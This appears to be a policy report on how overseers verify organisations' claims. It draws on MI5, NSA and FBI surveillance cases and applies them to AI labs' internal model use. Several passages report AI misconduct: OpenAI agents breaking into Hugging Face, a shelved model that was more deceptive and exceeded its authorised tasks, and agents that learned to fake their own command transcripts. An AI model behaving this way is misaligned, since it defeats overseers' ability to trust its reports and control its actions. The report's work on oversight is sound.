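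On 13 December members of MI5's legal team went to the BBC and listened to a recording of one of the calls. Five days later the government told the judge that its evidence might be wrong, and in January 2025 MI5 apologised. De Simone wrote in the BBC's *MI5 lied to courts to protect violent neo-Nazi spy* that the agency had "aggressively maintained its position" until he produced his proof. Without the recording, the court would have had to choose between his word and MI5's.

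MI5 then ran an internal investigation, and an outside lawyer, Sir Jonathan Jones, carried out a separate review. Both concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court. Neither had asked De Simone what was said or whether he had more recordings. He had more, and they showed that Officer 2 had discussed X in every substantial call and had also departed from the policy in relation to five other people. The investigators reviewed the new recordings but did not change their conclusion.

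Carr and colleagues refused to rely on either investigation. They thought people who had already reached a firm conclusion would find it hard to reconsider it fairly. They also found that the public version of Jones's report was not a fair account of the secret one, because it omitted IPCO's investigation and its original view that MI5 had revealed X's role. When a lab commissions a review of its own false statement, the overseer should ask whether the reviewers contacted everyone involved outside the lab before deciding what had happened.

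### What the July 2026 report found

In September 2025 the Prime Minister ordered a new investigation led by Sir John Goldring, the Deputy Investigatory Powers Commissioner. By December his team had sought and reviewed a great many documents beyond those given to the courts, according to IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* (2025).

Goldring found that Officer 2 had known throughout that he had revealed X's role and had failed to report it. Others at MI5 also knew but let the false account take hold. Nobody had obtained proper authorisation for the disclosure, despite the record inspectors had found. These findings appear in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). A summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), adds that Goldring accused one senior officer of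 repeated "lies" and found that another had misrepresented what he had been told.

MI5 missed several chances to correct the record. One came in 2022, when the special advocates asked questions before the main hearing. Others came with IPCO's draft report and the Commissioner's letter in December 2023. Each time, MI5 could have gone back to the file and to everyone who had known about the calls. When it gave its assurance to IPCO, it relied on the answers it had already given to the advocates and the court. Goldring found that MI5 should certainly have checked further by the time it gave IPCO a second assurance.

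He found that the file itself should have prompted an inquiry. It showed that MI5 had considered letting Officer 2 reveal X's role and had recorded an authorisation. Anyone who compared that record with Witness A's statement would have had an obvious reason to ask Officer 2 whether he had used the authorisation. A bare "no" should not have settled the matter, because Officer 2 had kept no note of long conversations about a dangerous informant.

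MI5's lawyers could also have caught the problem. British public bodies owe the courts a duty of candour, which requires them to give the full and accurate facts, including unfavourable ones. The lawyers assumed that everyone who contributed to MI5's statements understood this duty, and did not explain it. Officer 2 gave his account to Witness A, who signed a statement that the lawyers sent to the court. Each recipient could assume that someone earlier had been careful.

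Goldring's conclusion that someone lied is better supported than the earlier finding that nobody did, because he had more documents and De Simone's records from the start. But he was acting for IPCO when he investigated how MI5 had misled it, and some of his findings are disputed. No court has ruled on whether any officer lied. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the High Court decided contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, though police can still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors. In *Spies and judges*, Green criticises that decision but accepts that a court can't simply adopt another investigator's findings.

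### Tracing each statement to a person

Witness A's evidence was a "corporate" witness statement, in which one person speaks for an organization. Such statements are convenient, but they can hide the fact that a firm claim depends on one person's memory. Carr and colleagues therefore set out what a government body must do when a statement in court relies on what someone else remembers. An overseer can ask a lab to do the same:

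1. Name the person who saw or did the thing described, and give the date on which somebody asked them about it.
2. State whether they relied on a record or on memory, and how confident they are.
3. Have them read the exact passage that relies on them and confirm that it is right.
4. State whether anybody tested their account independently.

The overseer should then check the passage against the file, because the person named may be mistaken or lying. Officer 2 might well have confirmed a false sentence if someone had shown it to him. But he would have had to confirm it under his own name, and the court would have known that MI5's case depended on his memory.

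Suppose a lab's general counsel writes to a regulator that nobody outside the evaluation team used a new model before its safety review. She heard this from the head of safety, who heard it from the team's manager. The manager knows what his own team did, but he can't know what every other team did. To support the claim, the lab would need a named person to vouch for each system that held the weights, such as the engineer who controls access to it. Drawing up that list may reveal a system that nobody has checked, in which case the lab should say in the letter that it doesn't know whether anyone else used the model there.

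Employees may be reluctant to put their names to a claim that could turn out to be false. The lab can give the names to the overseer in confidence, just as MI5 could have named its officers in a secret hearing. It should also tell each person in writing beforehand that they must include unfavourable facts and correct any mistake they discover later. SB 53 creates no general duty of candour, so the overseer would have to put these terms in its request.

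### Documents from lawsuits and records requests

A lawsuit can expose internal documents without a leak. In 2019, while the campaign group Liberty was challenging Britain's surveillance law in court, the duty of candour required the government to disclose that MI5 had failed to delete data. Liberty's account, published by about:intel, lists the documents it received, with redactions: correspondence between MI5 and IPCO, a letter to the Home Secretary, inspection reports, part of an MI5 handbook, the Commissioner's ruling, and a summary of an independent review.

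The documents contained admissions that MI5 had not made in public. In May 2019 its compliance staff wrote that they did not know what data a second computer system held. According to the handbook, there was "very little assurance" that MI5 was following judges' conditions on retaining confidential messages between lawyers and clients. The documents also gave conflicting dates. The independent review traced the compliance risks back to 2010, while IPCO's inspection reports gave 2014 as the earliest that MI5 knew of them. The Commissioner conceded in his ruling that "we are dependent on staff being trusted to act in a lawful manner".

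MI5 had told the Commissioner about the problem before the government disclosed it to Liberty, so the lawsuit informed the public more than it informed the Commissioner. The lawsuit also gave Liberty material for the later tribunal case. MI5 and IPCO wrote the disclosed documents for other readers, before they knew that Liberty would see them, which makes the documents more reliable than a statement prepared for the lawsuit. These written records may help explain why the duty of candour worked better here than in the Agent X case, where the crucial conversations left no written record at MI5.

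Freedom of information requests can also obtain documents that an agency wrote for someone else. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued for records of the FBI's breaches of Section 702. On 18 March 2026, Judge James Boasberg gave the FBI until 10 April to process 28 pages, which included correspondence with Congress. *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) gives Cato's side of what happened next. The Justice Department emailed 14 heavily redacted pages on 13 April and withheld the other 14 completely, although the FBI appeared to have finished its review by 23 March. Congress was due to vote on renewing Section 702 two days after the pages arrived.

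Eddington reports that the redacted pages still showed careless searches by FBI staff. But even with a court order, the government decided what to black out, and the documents came too late to be much use before the vote. This route is even weaker for AI labs because freedom of information laws cover public bodies. A requester could ask an agency for its emails with a lab but could not request records from the lab itself. California and New York have also exempted labs' reports on internal use from such requests.

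### Outside evidence about AI labs

Electricity use can show whether a lab could have done a large training run. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. To reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 of these chips would have to run for about 29 days, drawing 140 megawatts. If a lab denied training a large model but its data centre had drawn that much power all month, an overseer would have good reason to ask why, though the lab might have used the power to serve customers.

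Cloud bills are a precise record of how many chips a lab rented and for how long. The lab can't edit the cloud company's copy, so an overseer can use it to check the lab's job logs. But cloud companies keep their customers' information confidential, and some have invested in the labs they serve, so the overseer would probably need a legal power to demand the bills. A lab that owns its data centres has no such bills.

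Outside researchers who test whether a released model behaves as its developer promised should record the date and model version, because the developer may update the model afterwards. Their results can contradict a claim about the model's behavior, but can't establish whether the developer ran all the tests it reported running before release.

**Other organizations' logs.** When an AI agent visits a website, the site's log can record the time, the network address and what the agent sent. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so an overseer could check OpenAI's account of the attack against Hugging Face's records, provided the models had not altered them. But a site's owner may not realise that a visitor was an AI agent. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from Anthropic's model in their records for 81 days before the company told them about it. An overseer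 could ask a lab for the network addresses its agents use, then ask the owners of sensitive sites to search their logs for those addresses. It would have to do this before the sites delete their logs.

**Court discovery.** In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing for the model GPT-4o into a week. So far that is only one side's allegation. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiff's lawyers could ask for the test schedule, the results and the messages about the launch date. But there can be no case until somebody has been harmed, many cases settle before discovery, and judges often let companies keep the documents they hand over confidential.

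A company writes its own securities filings, so they are not independent evidence, but lying in them is riskier than lying in a blog post. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they must prove intent or recklessness. Anthropic now faces this liability as a listed company. An overseer can compare what a lab told investors about its security or internal use with what it reported to California, and ask about every difference. But companies tend to fill these documents with warnings about what "could" go wrong. A false statement also counts only if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and one about a skipped safety review might not.

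### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

Outsiders can sometimes spot a possible breach by comparing two documents a lab has published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

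OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had explained that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. There appears to have been no public ruling on the complaint by early December 2026.

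The complaint is a reasonable basis for an investigation, but it does not establish a breach, because The Midas Project could see that OpenAI had not described the safeguards but not whether they existed. OpenAI's explanation may be an honest account of what it had always meant, but OpenAI published it with the model, after deciding on the release. An overseer could settle the question with internal records from before the release. OpenAI's defence would be strong if the safety team had discussed the narrower reading while drafting the framework, and weak if the team had planned to add the safeguards and then dropped them to meet a launch date.

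Even if its reading was wrong, OpenAI might escape a penalty under SB 53's good-faith exemption.

### Models used only inside the company

The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had released the model and published a safety report about it. If OpenAI had used the model only internally, outsiders might not have known it existed. Most independent evidence reveals little about such models.

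| Evidence | What it could reveal about a model used only inside a lab |
|---|---|
| Power and cloud records | That chips were busy, but not which model they were running |
| Tests of released models | Nothing directly |
| Other organizations' logs | What the model did on outside systems, if anyone can identify it |
| Court discovery | Internal logs and messages, if somebody sues and the case gets that far |
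| Securities filings | Only what the lab tells investors |

Even power records, which could expose a huge training run, are of little use once training ends. A team of engineers might need only 72 chips to run the finished model. On the earlier assumptions, those chips would draw about 100 kilowatts, which is less than a thousandth of what the 100,000-chip data centre uses and too little to pick out from the electricity meter.

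If no outside evidence contradicts a lab's claim about internal use of its models, the overseer has learned very little, because there may be nobody outside the lab who knew enough to contradict it.

An overseer could arrange for better evidence in advance by requiring the lab to send an outside body a digital fingerprint of its job log every day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log. Editing even one entry would change the code, but the outside body could not use the code to read the log. A year later, inspectors could recalculate the code from the lab's log and compare it with the one sent at the time to see whether anyone had altered the entries. They would still have to look elsewhere for jobs the lab never logged.

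## Acting on a finding, and keeping the overseer able to act

When inspectors find that a lab has altered its job log, somebody must have the power to make the lab change its behaviour. If nothing happens, managers learn that they can ignore inspections, and engineers have less reason to report later breaches, so the overseer hears about fewer of them.

Suppose a lab's managers expect that reporting a breach would cost $5 million in repairs, delays and lost business. If they keep quiet and the overseer finds out, the lab pays that $5 million plus a fine. With a fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, silence costs less on average unless the chance of discovery is above 83 per cent. A fine of $45 million lowers that threshold to 10 per cent. In general, silence costs more on average than disclosure once the chance of discovery exceeds *D*/(*D* + *F*), where *D* is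 the cost of disclosure and *F* is the fine.

Managers never have such exact figures, and a cover-up can damage a company far more than the fine. But the formula explains why inspections and substantial fines each achieve little without the other. An overseer can also reduce *D* by being more lenient with organizations that report promptly.

### The NSA's alert list

In 2009, the NSA came into conflict with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court over the phone records programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The records covered who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA had to renew its permission about every 90 days. Its analysts could search the stored records for a phone number only if specific facts gave them a "reasonable and articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to terrorists.

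The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that its computers compared with incoming call records. The agency had told the court that every number on the list met the suspicion standard. At a briefing in January 2009, NSD lawyers asked how the list worked and learned that this was wrong. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the standard. The Justice Department notified the court on 15 January.

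Alston & Bird's *The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* describes what the judge, Reggie Walton, did next. On 28 January he wrote that he was "exceptionally concerned" about an apparently flagrant violation of his orders. He was considering whether to end the programme, hold officials in contempt or refer them for professional discipline. He demanded sworn answers to a list of questions, including:

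- who in the government had known about the practice, by name and title, and since when;
- how it had come to light;
- why the NSA's inspector general, lawyers and compliance office had all missed it, although the court had ordered each of them to review the programme;
- whether the NSA could find and delete everything it had learned from the improper searches.

The NSA's director replied in February that no senior official had a "complete technical understanding" of how the agency's systems used the phone records, so nobody had realised that the list broke the court's orders. The NSA had since blocked automated processes from reaching the records, and it asked the judge not to order anything further.

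Walton refused, and on 2 March he barred the NSA from searching the stored records unless the court approved each phone number beforehand. The agency could search without approval only when someone's life was in danger, and had to report every such search immediately. It could still collect new records. The NSA had not finished its end-to-end review of its systems, so Walton thought nobody could yet know whether the technical block was enough.

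That review turned up more breaches. The NSA had approved about 3,000 American phone numbers for searching without first having its lawyers check that the suspicion did not rest solely on constitutionally protected activity, such as political speech. It had also put unfiltered search results into a database that analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could open. If the judge had accepted the technical block in February and closed the matter, he might have learned about these breaches much later.

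By September the NSA had agreed to record its reasons for approving each number, log what analysts did, audit their decisions and train them before giving them access. On 3 September Walton let the agency approve its own searches again. Within weeks the Justice Department reported two more incidents, involving search results sent to an analyst who had not yet taken the new training. On Friday 25 September, Walton ordered the NSA to appear the following Monday and explain under oath.

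Peter Swire, the law professor who wrote the Alston & Bird chapter, sees the case as evidence that the court is an effective overseer. The court acted forcefully once it knew, but it had been renewing the programme based on a false description for more than two and a half years. It learned the truth only because government lawyers asked a technical question and passed on the answer.

### The power to refuse renewal

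Walton had so much power because the NSA needed a new order every few months. The agency had to convince him that it could follow the rules, and until it convinced him, its analysts had to ask him about every number. He did not have to prove that anyone had lied or work out a suitable fine.

The *2026 ASTR for CY2025* (2026), an annual statistical report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), confirms that the court can end, change or limit the government's authority and require it to fix problems. Swire credits the court's compliance rulings with two other large changes: the NSA chose to end a separate programme that collected records of internet messages, and it deleted all the upstream data it had gathered before October 2011.

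The court could not run Section 702 as it ran phone searches in 2009, because it has 11 judges and the programme had nearly 32,000 targets per judge in 2025. Refusing permission altogether would be drastic. NSA reporting based on Section 702 contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

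The court has always eventually approved the programme, even after finding serious breaches. An agency that expects this has less to fear from an annual review. The court has achieved more by changing the programme's terms. For example, to win approval in 2017, the NSA gave up collecting messages that only mentioned a target. An overseer of labs should likewise have some restriction available that it would be willing to impose.

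Congress has a similar power over the law itself, but it takes effect slowly. When Section 702 expired in June 2026, the agencies could keep collecting until March 2027, so the lapse put little immediate pressure on them.

### Penalties for individual FBI staff

Restricting a whole agency is too broad a response to one analyst's carelessness. In June 2023, after members of Congress asked what had happened to staff who ran improper searches, the FBI introduced its FISA Query Accountability Procedures, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes in detail. FBI lawyers investigate each noncompliant search and give the employee a chance to explain it. An assistant director then decides whether the employee was negligent. Since July 2024, people who approve improper searches can face consequences too.

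| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First negligent incident in 24 months | Loss of access to FISA data until the employee completes retraining and counselling with a lawyer |
| Second | The same, plus attending an NSD review; a lawyer must approve all the employee's searches for two weeks to a year |
| Third | Loss of access while an assistant director decides whether to restore it |
| Suspected reckless or intentional misconduct | Referral to the FBI's Inspection Division |

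Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI decided more than 800 matters under these procedures. It found negligence in six and referred one employee to the Inspection Division, for possibly avoiding the approval required for searches about journalists. Nobody had been found negligent twice. Most of the other cases involved typing errors and similar slips, so a low number of penalties does not by itself show leniency.

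One of the six cases does look lenient. An employee labelled a search for an American's data as a search for a foreigner's, to see the results without writing down a reason. The search itself met the query standard, but the employee apparently mislabelled it on purpose, and the FBI treated this as negligence. An overseer who reviews a lab's disciplinary record should read the few serious cases in full, because a decision like this wouldn't show up in the totals.

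The government's account of these penalties also needs checking. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet, states that any FBI employee involved in an incident immediately loses access to raw FISA data. The Inspector General found in 2025 that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it, for example after a typing error. The FBI may have tightened its practice since then. An auditor could find out by comparing the date of each incident with the date the employee's access stopped.

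Since October 2023, the FBI has also included a measure of FISA compliance in the annual assessments that affect field office heads' bonuses and promotions. The measure requires them to hold meetings about compliance at least twice a year, which they can do without preventing any breaches. The Inspector General could not tell whether the measure had helped. It judged that the accountability procedures probably had, but could not measure by how much.

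### The fall in FBI searches

Some FBI staff began calling losing access "FISA jail". Several witnesses told the Inspector General that colleagues were avoiding searches they should run, and that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. The FBI's reported U.S. person queries had fallen from 2,964,643 to 5,518 in three years.

| Year to November | U.S. person queries | What changed during the year |
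|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Very large batch jobs in one cyber investigation; later, approval for large batches and Section 702 data left out of searches by default |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Special approval for sensitive searches; new mandatory training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Accountability procedures; a lawyer's approval for every batch job |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer's approval for every U.S. person query |
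| 2025 | 7,413 | Participants filter switched off, then rebuilt so that its searches counted |

Fear of the accountability procedures can't explain most of this fall. About 96 per cent of it happened between 2021 and 2022, before the procedures existed, and one investigation had made the 2021 figure unusually high. The change in the default setting was probably the largest cause, because in many earlier searches users had included Section 702 data unintentionally.

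The later fall, from 57,094 to 5,518, is harder to explain. It followed the accountability procedures, but Congress's new approval requirement took effect in the same period. Witnesses blamed the paperwork, repeated questions from auditors and fear of discipline. Some also said that many searches return nothing, so a user may decide that "the juice is not worth the squeeze". Other users may have switched to the participants filter, which was not logged.

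The evidence of fear is second-hand. None of the interviewed employees who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, though they may not have wanted to admit that to an inspector general. Supervision may also reassure staff. One mid-sized field office requires written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches about foreigners, and its agents and analysts appreciated the "top cover" this gave them.

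Total searches rose by 34 per cent in 2025, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that sensitive searches, such as those about politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 to 839. If fear were the main influence on staff, they would probably have avoided sensitive searches most. According to The Record, the FBI's letter to Congress did not explain the overall increase. One possible cause is that the FBI switched off the participants filter early in 2025, which would have added some previously uncounted searches to the official count. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

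The FBI, the NSD and the Inspector General have not studied why searches fell, so nobody knows how much of the decline came from staff dropping improper searches and how much from staff avoiding useful ones. To investigate whether staff avoided useful searches, the FBI could still take 200 closed national security cases at random, ask experienced analysts which searches the facts would have justified, and count how many of those nobody ran. If it had introduced the accountability procedures in half its field offices six months before the rest, it could also have compared the two groups.

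A lab that starts disciplining staff for misusing its monitored coding tools may see the number of monitored sessions fall. It should compare that number with the total computing time its researchers use. If computing time hasn't fallen too, the researchers have probably moved their work somewhere the lab isn't watching. The lab can make this less likely by giving staff a practice system where mistakes have no consequences, which almost every witness at the FBI wanted. It can also reserve its harshest penalties for people who hide a breach.

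### Auditors without staff and a board without a quorum

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing was too small for its job even before it lost its independence. During the Inspector General's review, its national security unit had three FBI employees and three contractors. The office had chosen candidates for some of its many vacancies, but a government hiring freeze in January 2025 kept it from appointing them. The contractors' agreement was due to end in 2026, which would remove half the unit. It had started ten audits since 2020 and finished five.

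Since losing its assistant director in 2025, the office has been part of the Inspection Division and led by an acting section chief. Its staff told the Inspector General that their mission had not changed. But its head now reports to an assistant director instead of being one, which makes it easier to overrule or ignore an unwelcome audit.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should have five members, but President Trump removed its three Democrats in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams. The board therefore had no quorum to vote on its April 2026 report on Section 702, which is a staff report. In 2023 the board had split three to two in favour of requiring a judge's approval for searches of Americans' data, with Williams in the minority. The 2026 report may be accurate, and it mentions the fear of discipline and other possible reasons for the fall in searches. But a report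 from a full board could have included a dissent showing readers which conclusions the members disputed.

Legislators who set up an overseer for AI labs can make it harder to weaken by funding it through a fee on the labs instead of an annual budget vote, letting members stay until their successors take office, and requiring it to publish its vacancies every quarter. Anyone relying on a report that found no problems should check how many people produced it and whether the overseer still had enough votes to issue a critical one.

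### The ruling that the government has not released

American law gives the government 180 days to declassify important rulings by the surveillance court. The deadline for the March 2026 ruling, in which the judge objected to the agencies' filtering tools, passed on 13 September. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the government still had not published the ruling on 4 December, 82 days after the deadline.

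The government had many reminders. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the ruling by 15 May, and the administration ignored them, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. In July, senators asked Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, in writing whether he would declassify the ruling within the 180 days, and he answered "Yes." In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, along with the names of the officials responsible. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes these exchanges.

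EPIC filed a public-records request on 7 October. Eight days later ODNI agreed to handle it quickly, but it did not answer EPIC's next two emails (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). EPIC sued on 24 November.

The government has offered little explanation. Before his confirmation as Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton told senators that the government was "working arduously to expeditiously declassify" the ruling. The White House, the Justice Department and ODNI did not answer WIRED's questions. The Justice Department is appealing the parts that restrict its filtering tools, which might explain some of the delay, but officials do not appear to have given that reason. ODNI's annual report describes the 180 days as the deadline for completing a declassification review, whereas EPIC reads the law as requiring publication by then.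 Even on ODNI's reading, the public should by now know whether the review is finished.

The agencies' fact sheets from March 2026 advertise a 98.9 per cent compliance rate for FBI searches of Americans' data but don't mention the court's objections. Members of Congress can read the ruling in secret but can't discuss its contents with voters. In June Senator Dick Durbin, who has read it, predicted that other senators would think differently about FISA and Americans' rights if they read it too. In October, 23 groups urged congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 while the administration withholds the ruling. Refusing to renew it would at least impose a consequence on the officials responsible for the delay.

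A publication deadline needs a consequence for missing it. A law on AI labs could require the overseer to publish an unclassified summary within a week if officials miss the date. California's first summary of incident notices is due in January 2027. If it is late, legislators should ask why before delay becomes routine.

### What overseers can do to a lab

The overseers of AI labs mostly have to rely on fines. If disclosure costs 5 million dollars or euros, as assumed earlier, the maximum fines create very different incentives.

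| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery above which silence costs more |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 83 per cent |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 83 per cent |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 63 per cent |
| EU AI Act, company with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | 1.6 per cent |

A regulator will seldom impose the maximum fine, but by hiding one breach, a lab may commit several violations. Even so, the American fines are too small to change a large lab's decision unless they come with bad publicity or a lawsuit. The European fine is large enough by itself. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, but this does little about a model the company uses only internally.

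Government customers could also put pressure on a lab through contracts that let them inspect its records and cancel if it refuses. In the United States, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and an insider who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. If a federal contract made payment depend on the lab monitoring its internal models, a lab that lied about the monitoring could face this penalty. But a department that relies on a lab's models may not want to lose them, and officials could use the threat of cancellation to win concessions unrelated to safety.

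Investors can sell their shares, sue over misleading statements or replace directors. They respond to anything that threatens the company's value, including a scandal about a hidden breach. But they may prefer that the company keep quiet about a breach nobody else has noticed, so an overseer shouldn't count on their support.

None of the three laws requires a lab to get and renew permission to train a model or use it internally. New York's disclosure statement comes closest, but it contains nothing about safety. A regulator that finds a breach therefore has to prove it while the lab carries on. In 2009, by contrast, the NSA had to prove its case to the judge before its analysts could search freely again.

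A legislature could create a similar permission, renewable every year, for the most capable internal models. If a lab misreported how it used such a model, the regulator could let the lab keep the model but require approval for each new use until an end-to-end review was complete. Labs would object that this could delay useful research, including safety research, and that a government could refuse permission for political reasons. Both dangers are real, and they are good reasons to limit the permission to a few models, set the grounds for refusal in law and allow a quick appeal. The court's record with Section 702 suggests that the regulator might also come to approve every renewal, however the lab behaved.

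Enforcement has barely begun. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 appears to have been announced, and the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI has produced no public ruling. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January. The European Commission has had the power to fine makers of general-purpose models only since August, and does not appear to have used it. A lack of fines this early is weak evidence about whether labs are complying, but it means no lab has yet seen a competitor penalized for hiding something.

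### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

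The decision is good evidence that safety tests can change what OpenAI does, even when a delay hurts its business, but it doesn't show that anyone outside OpenAI could have stopped the release. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. If its managers had released the model anyway, SB 53 would have required them to publish a report about it, and California could have sought a fine if they had broken their own safety framework. But the Act gives no official the power to approve or refuse a release. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

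Outsiders also can't tell how often OpenAI or any other lab has faced the same choice and released the model. To learn that, an overseer would need the test results for every model considered for release, including those that passed, along with the standard in force at the time of each decision and any exceptions managers granted.

A company that shelves a model's release can still use the model internally. A model that deceives people and exceeds its authority could do damage inside a lab, where it may have access to code, computing power and other models. An overseer should therefore ask whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after September, for which tasks, and who approved it. If OpenAI also restricted internal use, its access logs should show when the restrictions began.

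## Applying the methods to one lab's claim about internal deployment

An overseer could ask OpenAI for the access logs of a shelved model, a method that has exposed breaches at the FBI and the NSA. Some methods used on intelligence agencies work less well on labs, and a few should work better.

### How labs differ from intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies exercise public power under statutes that usually give somebody a right to inspect them, whereas labs are private companies that outsiders mostly enter by invitation. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*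 (2026), safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of the four organizations, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's access is limited, but that OpenAI has agreed to let it describe those limits publicly.

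Illinois leaves less to the labs. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), its law requires large developers to have an outside auditor check every year that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks, but the developers hire the auditor themselves.

Inspections are therefore less effective at labs, but insider reports should be more effective. An NSA analyst who describes a breach to an outsider may be committing a crime by disclosing classified information, while a lab employee usually risks only being fired and sued.

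Intelligence agencies also need their authority renewed periodically. This need seems to have pushed the NSA to disclose its forbidden searches in 2016, but it discouraged MI5 from reporting. Labs face no renewal date, which weakens incident notices but also gives managers one less reason to stay silent.

Congress and the courts set the rules for Section 702, but a lab writes much of its own safety framework. An overseer who samples the lab's records may find no breaches because the framework forbids little. But the framework is public, so outsiders can compare it with what the lab does, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's own safety claims. A lab could respond by claiming less, so an overseer using this approach should also publish a list of the claims the lab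 declined to make.

Labs change their systems within weeks. Government lawyers took about six months to decide what the FBI's participants filter did, and the FBI was still using the same filter when they finished. A lab might have replaced such a tool several times by then. Fast change weakens scheduled inspections because their findings go out of date. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Fast change can also help an overseer, since a lab can probably add a missing field to its log in days.

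AI agents now do much of a lab's work, so a model, rather than an employee, may break a rule. The FBI could ask an analyst why she ran a search, retrain her or take away her access. Such interviews and discipline mean little for an agent, and insider reports become weaker because no colleague is working beside it to notice odd behavior. Technical audits could become stronger, because an agent can leave a full transcript of its commands and often of its reasoning. Unlike with an analyst, an inspector can also give the same model the same task a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves.

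But the transcript has to be genuine. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Charnock and colleagues report that the agents had learned to fake the record of their own commands, and the investigators found such techniques in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed. Whenever a model reports on its own conduct or another model's, an inspector needs to confirm the report with outside evidence.

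### Bank supervisors, security inspectors and private auditors

Bank supervision is another possible model for checking labs, besides intelligence oversight. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, question staff at every level and examine a new product before it goes on sale, without first suspecting anyone of a breach. They can respond with anything from informal advice to an order. Wills recommends a similar system for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Companies would be legally required to accept supervision if they wanted to train models above a set amount of computing power. Supervisors could see how a lab uses its models internally and learn of new capabilities it has not announced.

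Bank supervision is more flexible than intelligence oversight. The FISC's judges decide whether a programme is lawful, but a bank supervisor can also tell a bank to stop doing something lawful but reckless. Under the intelligence model, however, a judge writes down the rule, the breach and the reasons, which makes it harder to go easy on an organization in private. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when the companies they oversee can offer them much higher salaries. Supervisors may also use their discretion arbitrarily, and hackers may target the secrets they hold. American law partly addresses the problem of deference by barring certain senior bank examiners, for a year, from paid work at institutions they have supervised.

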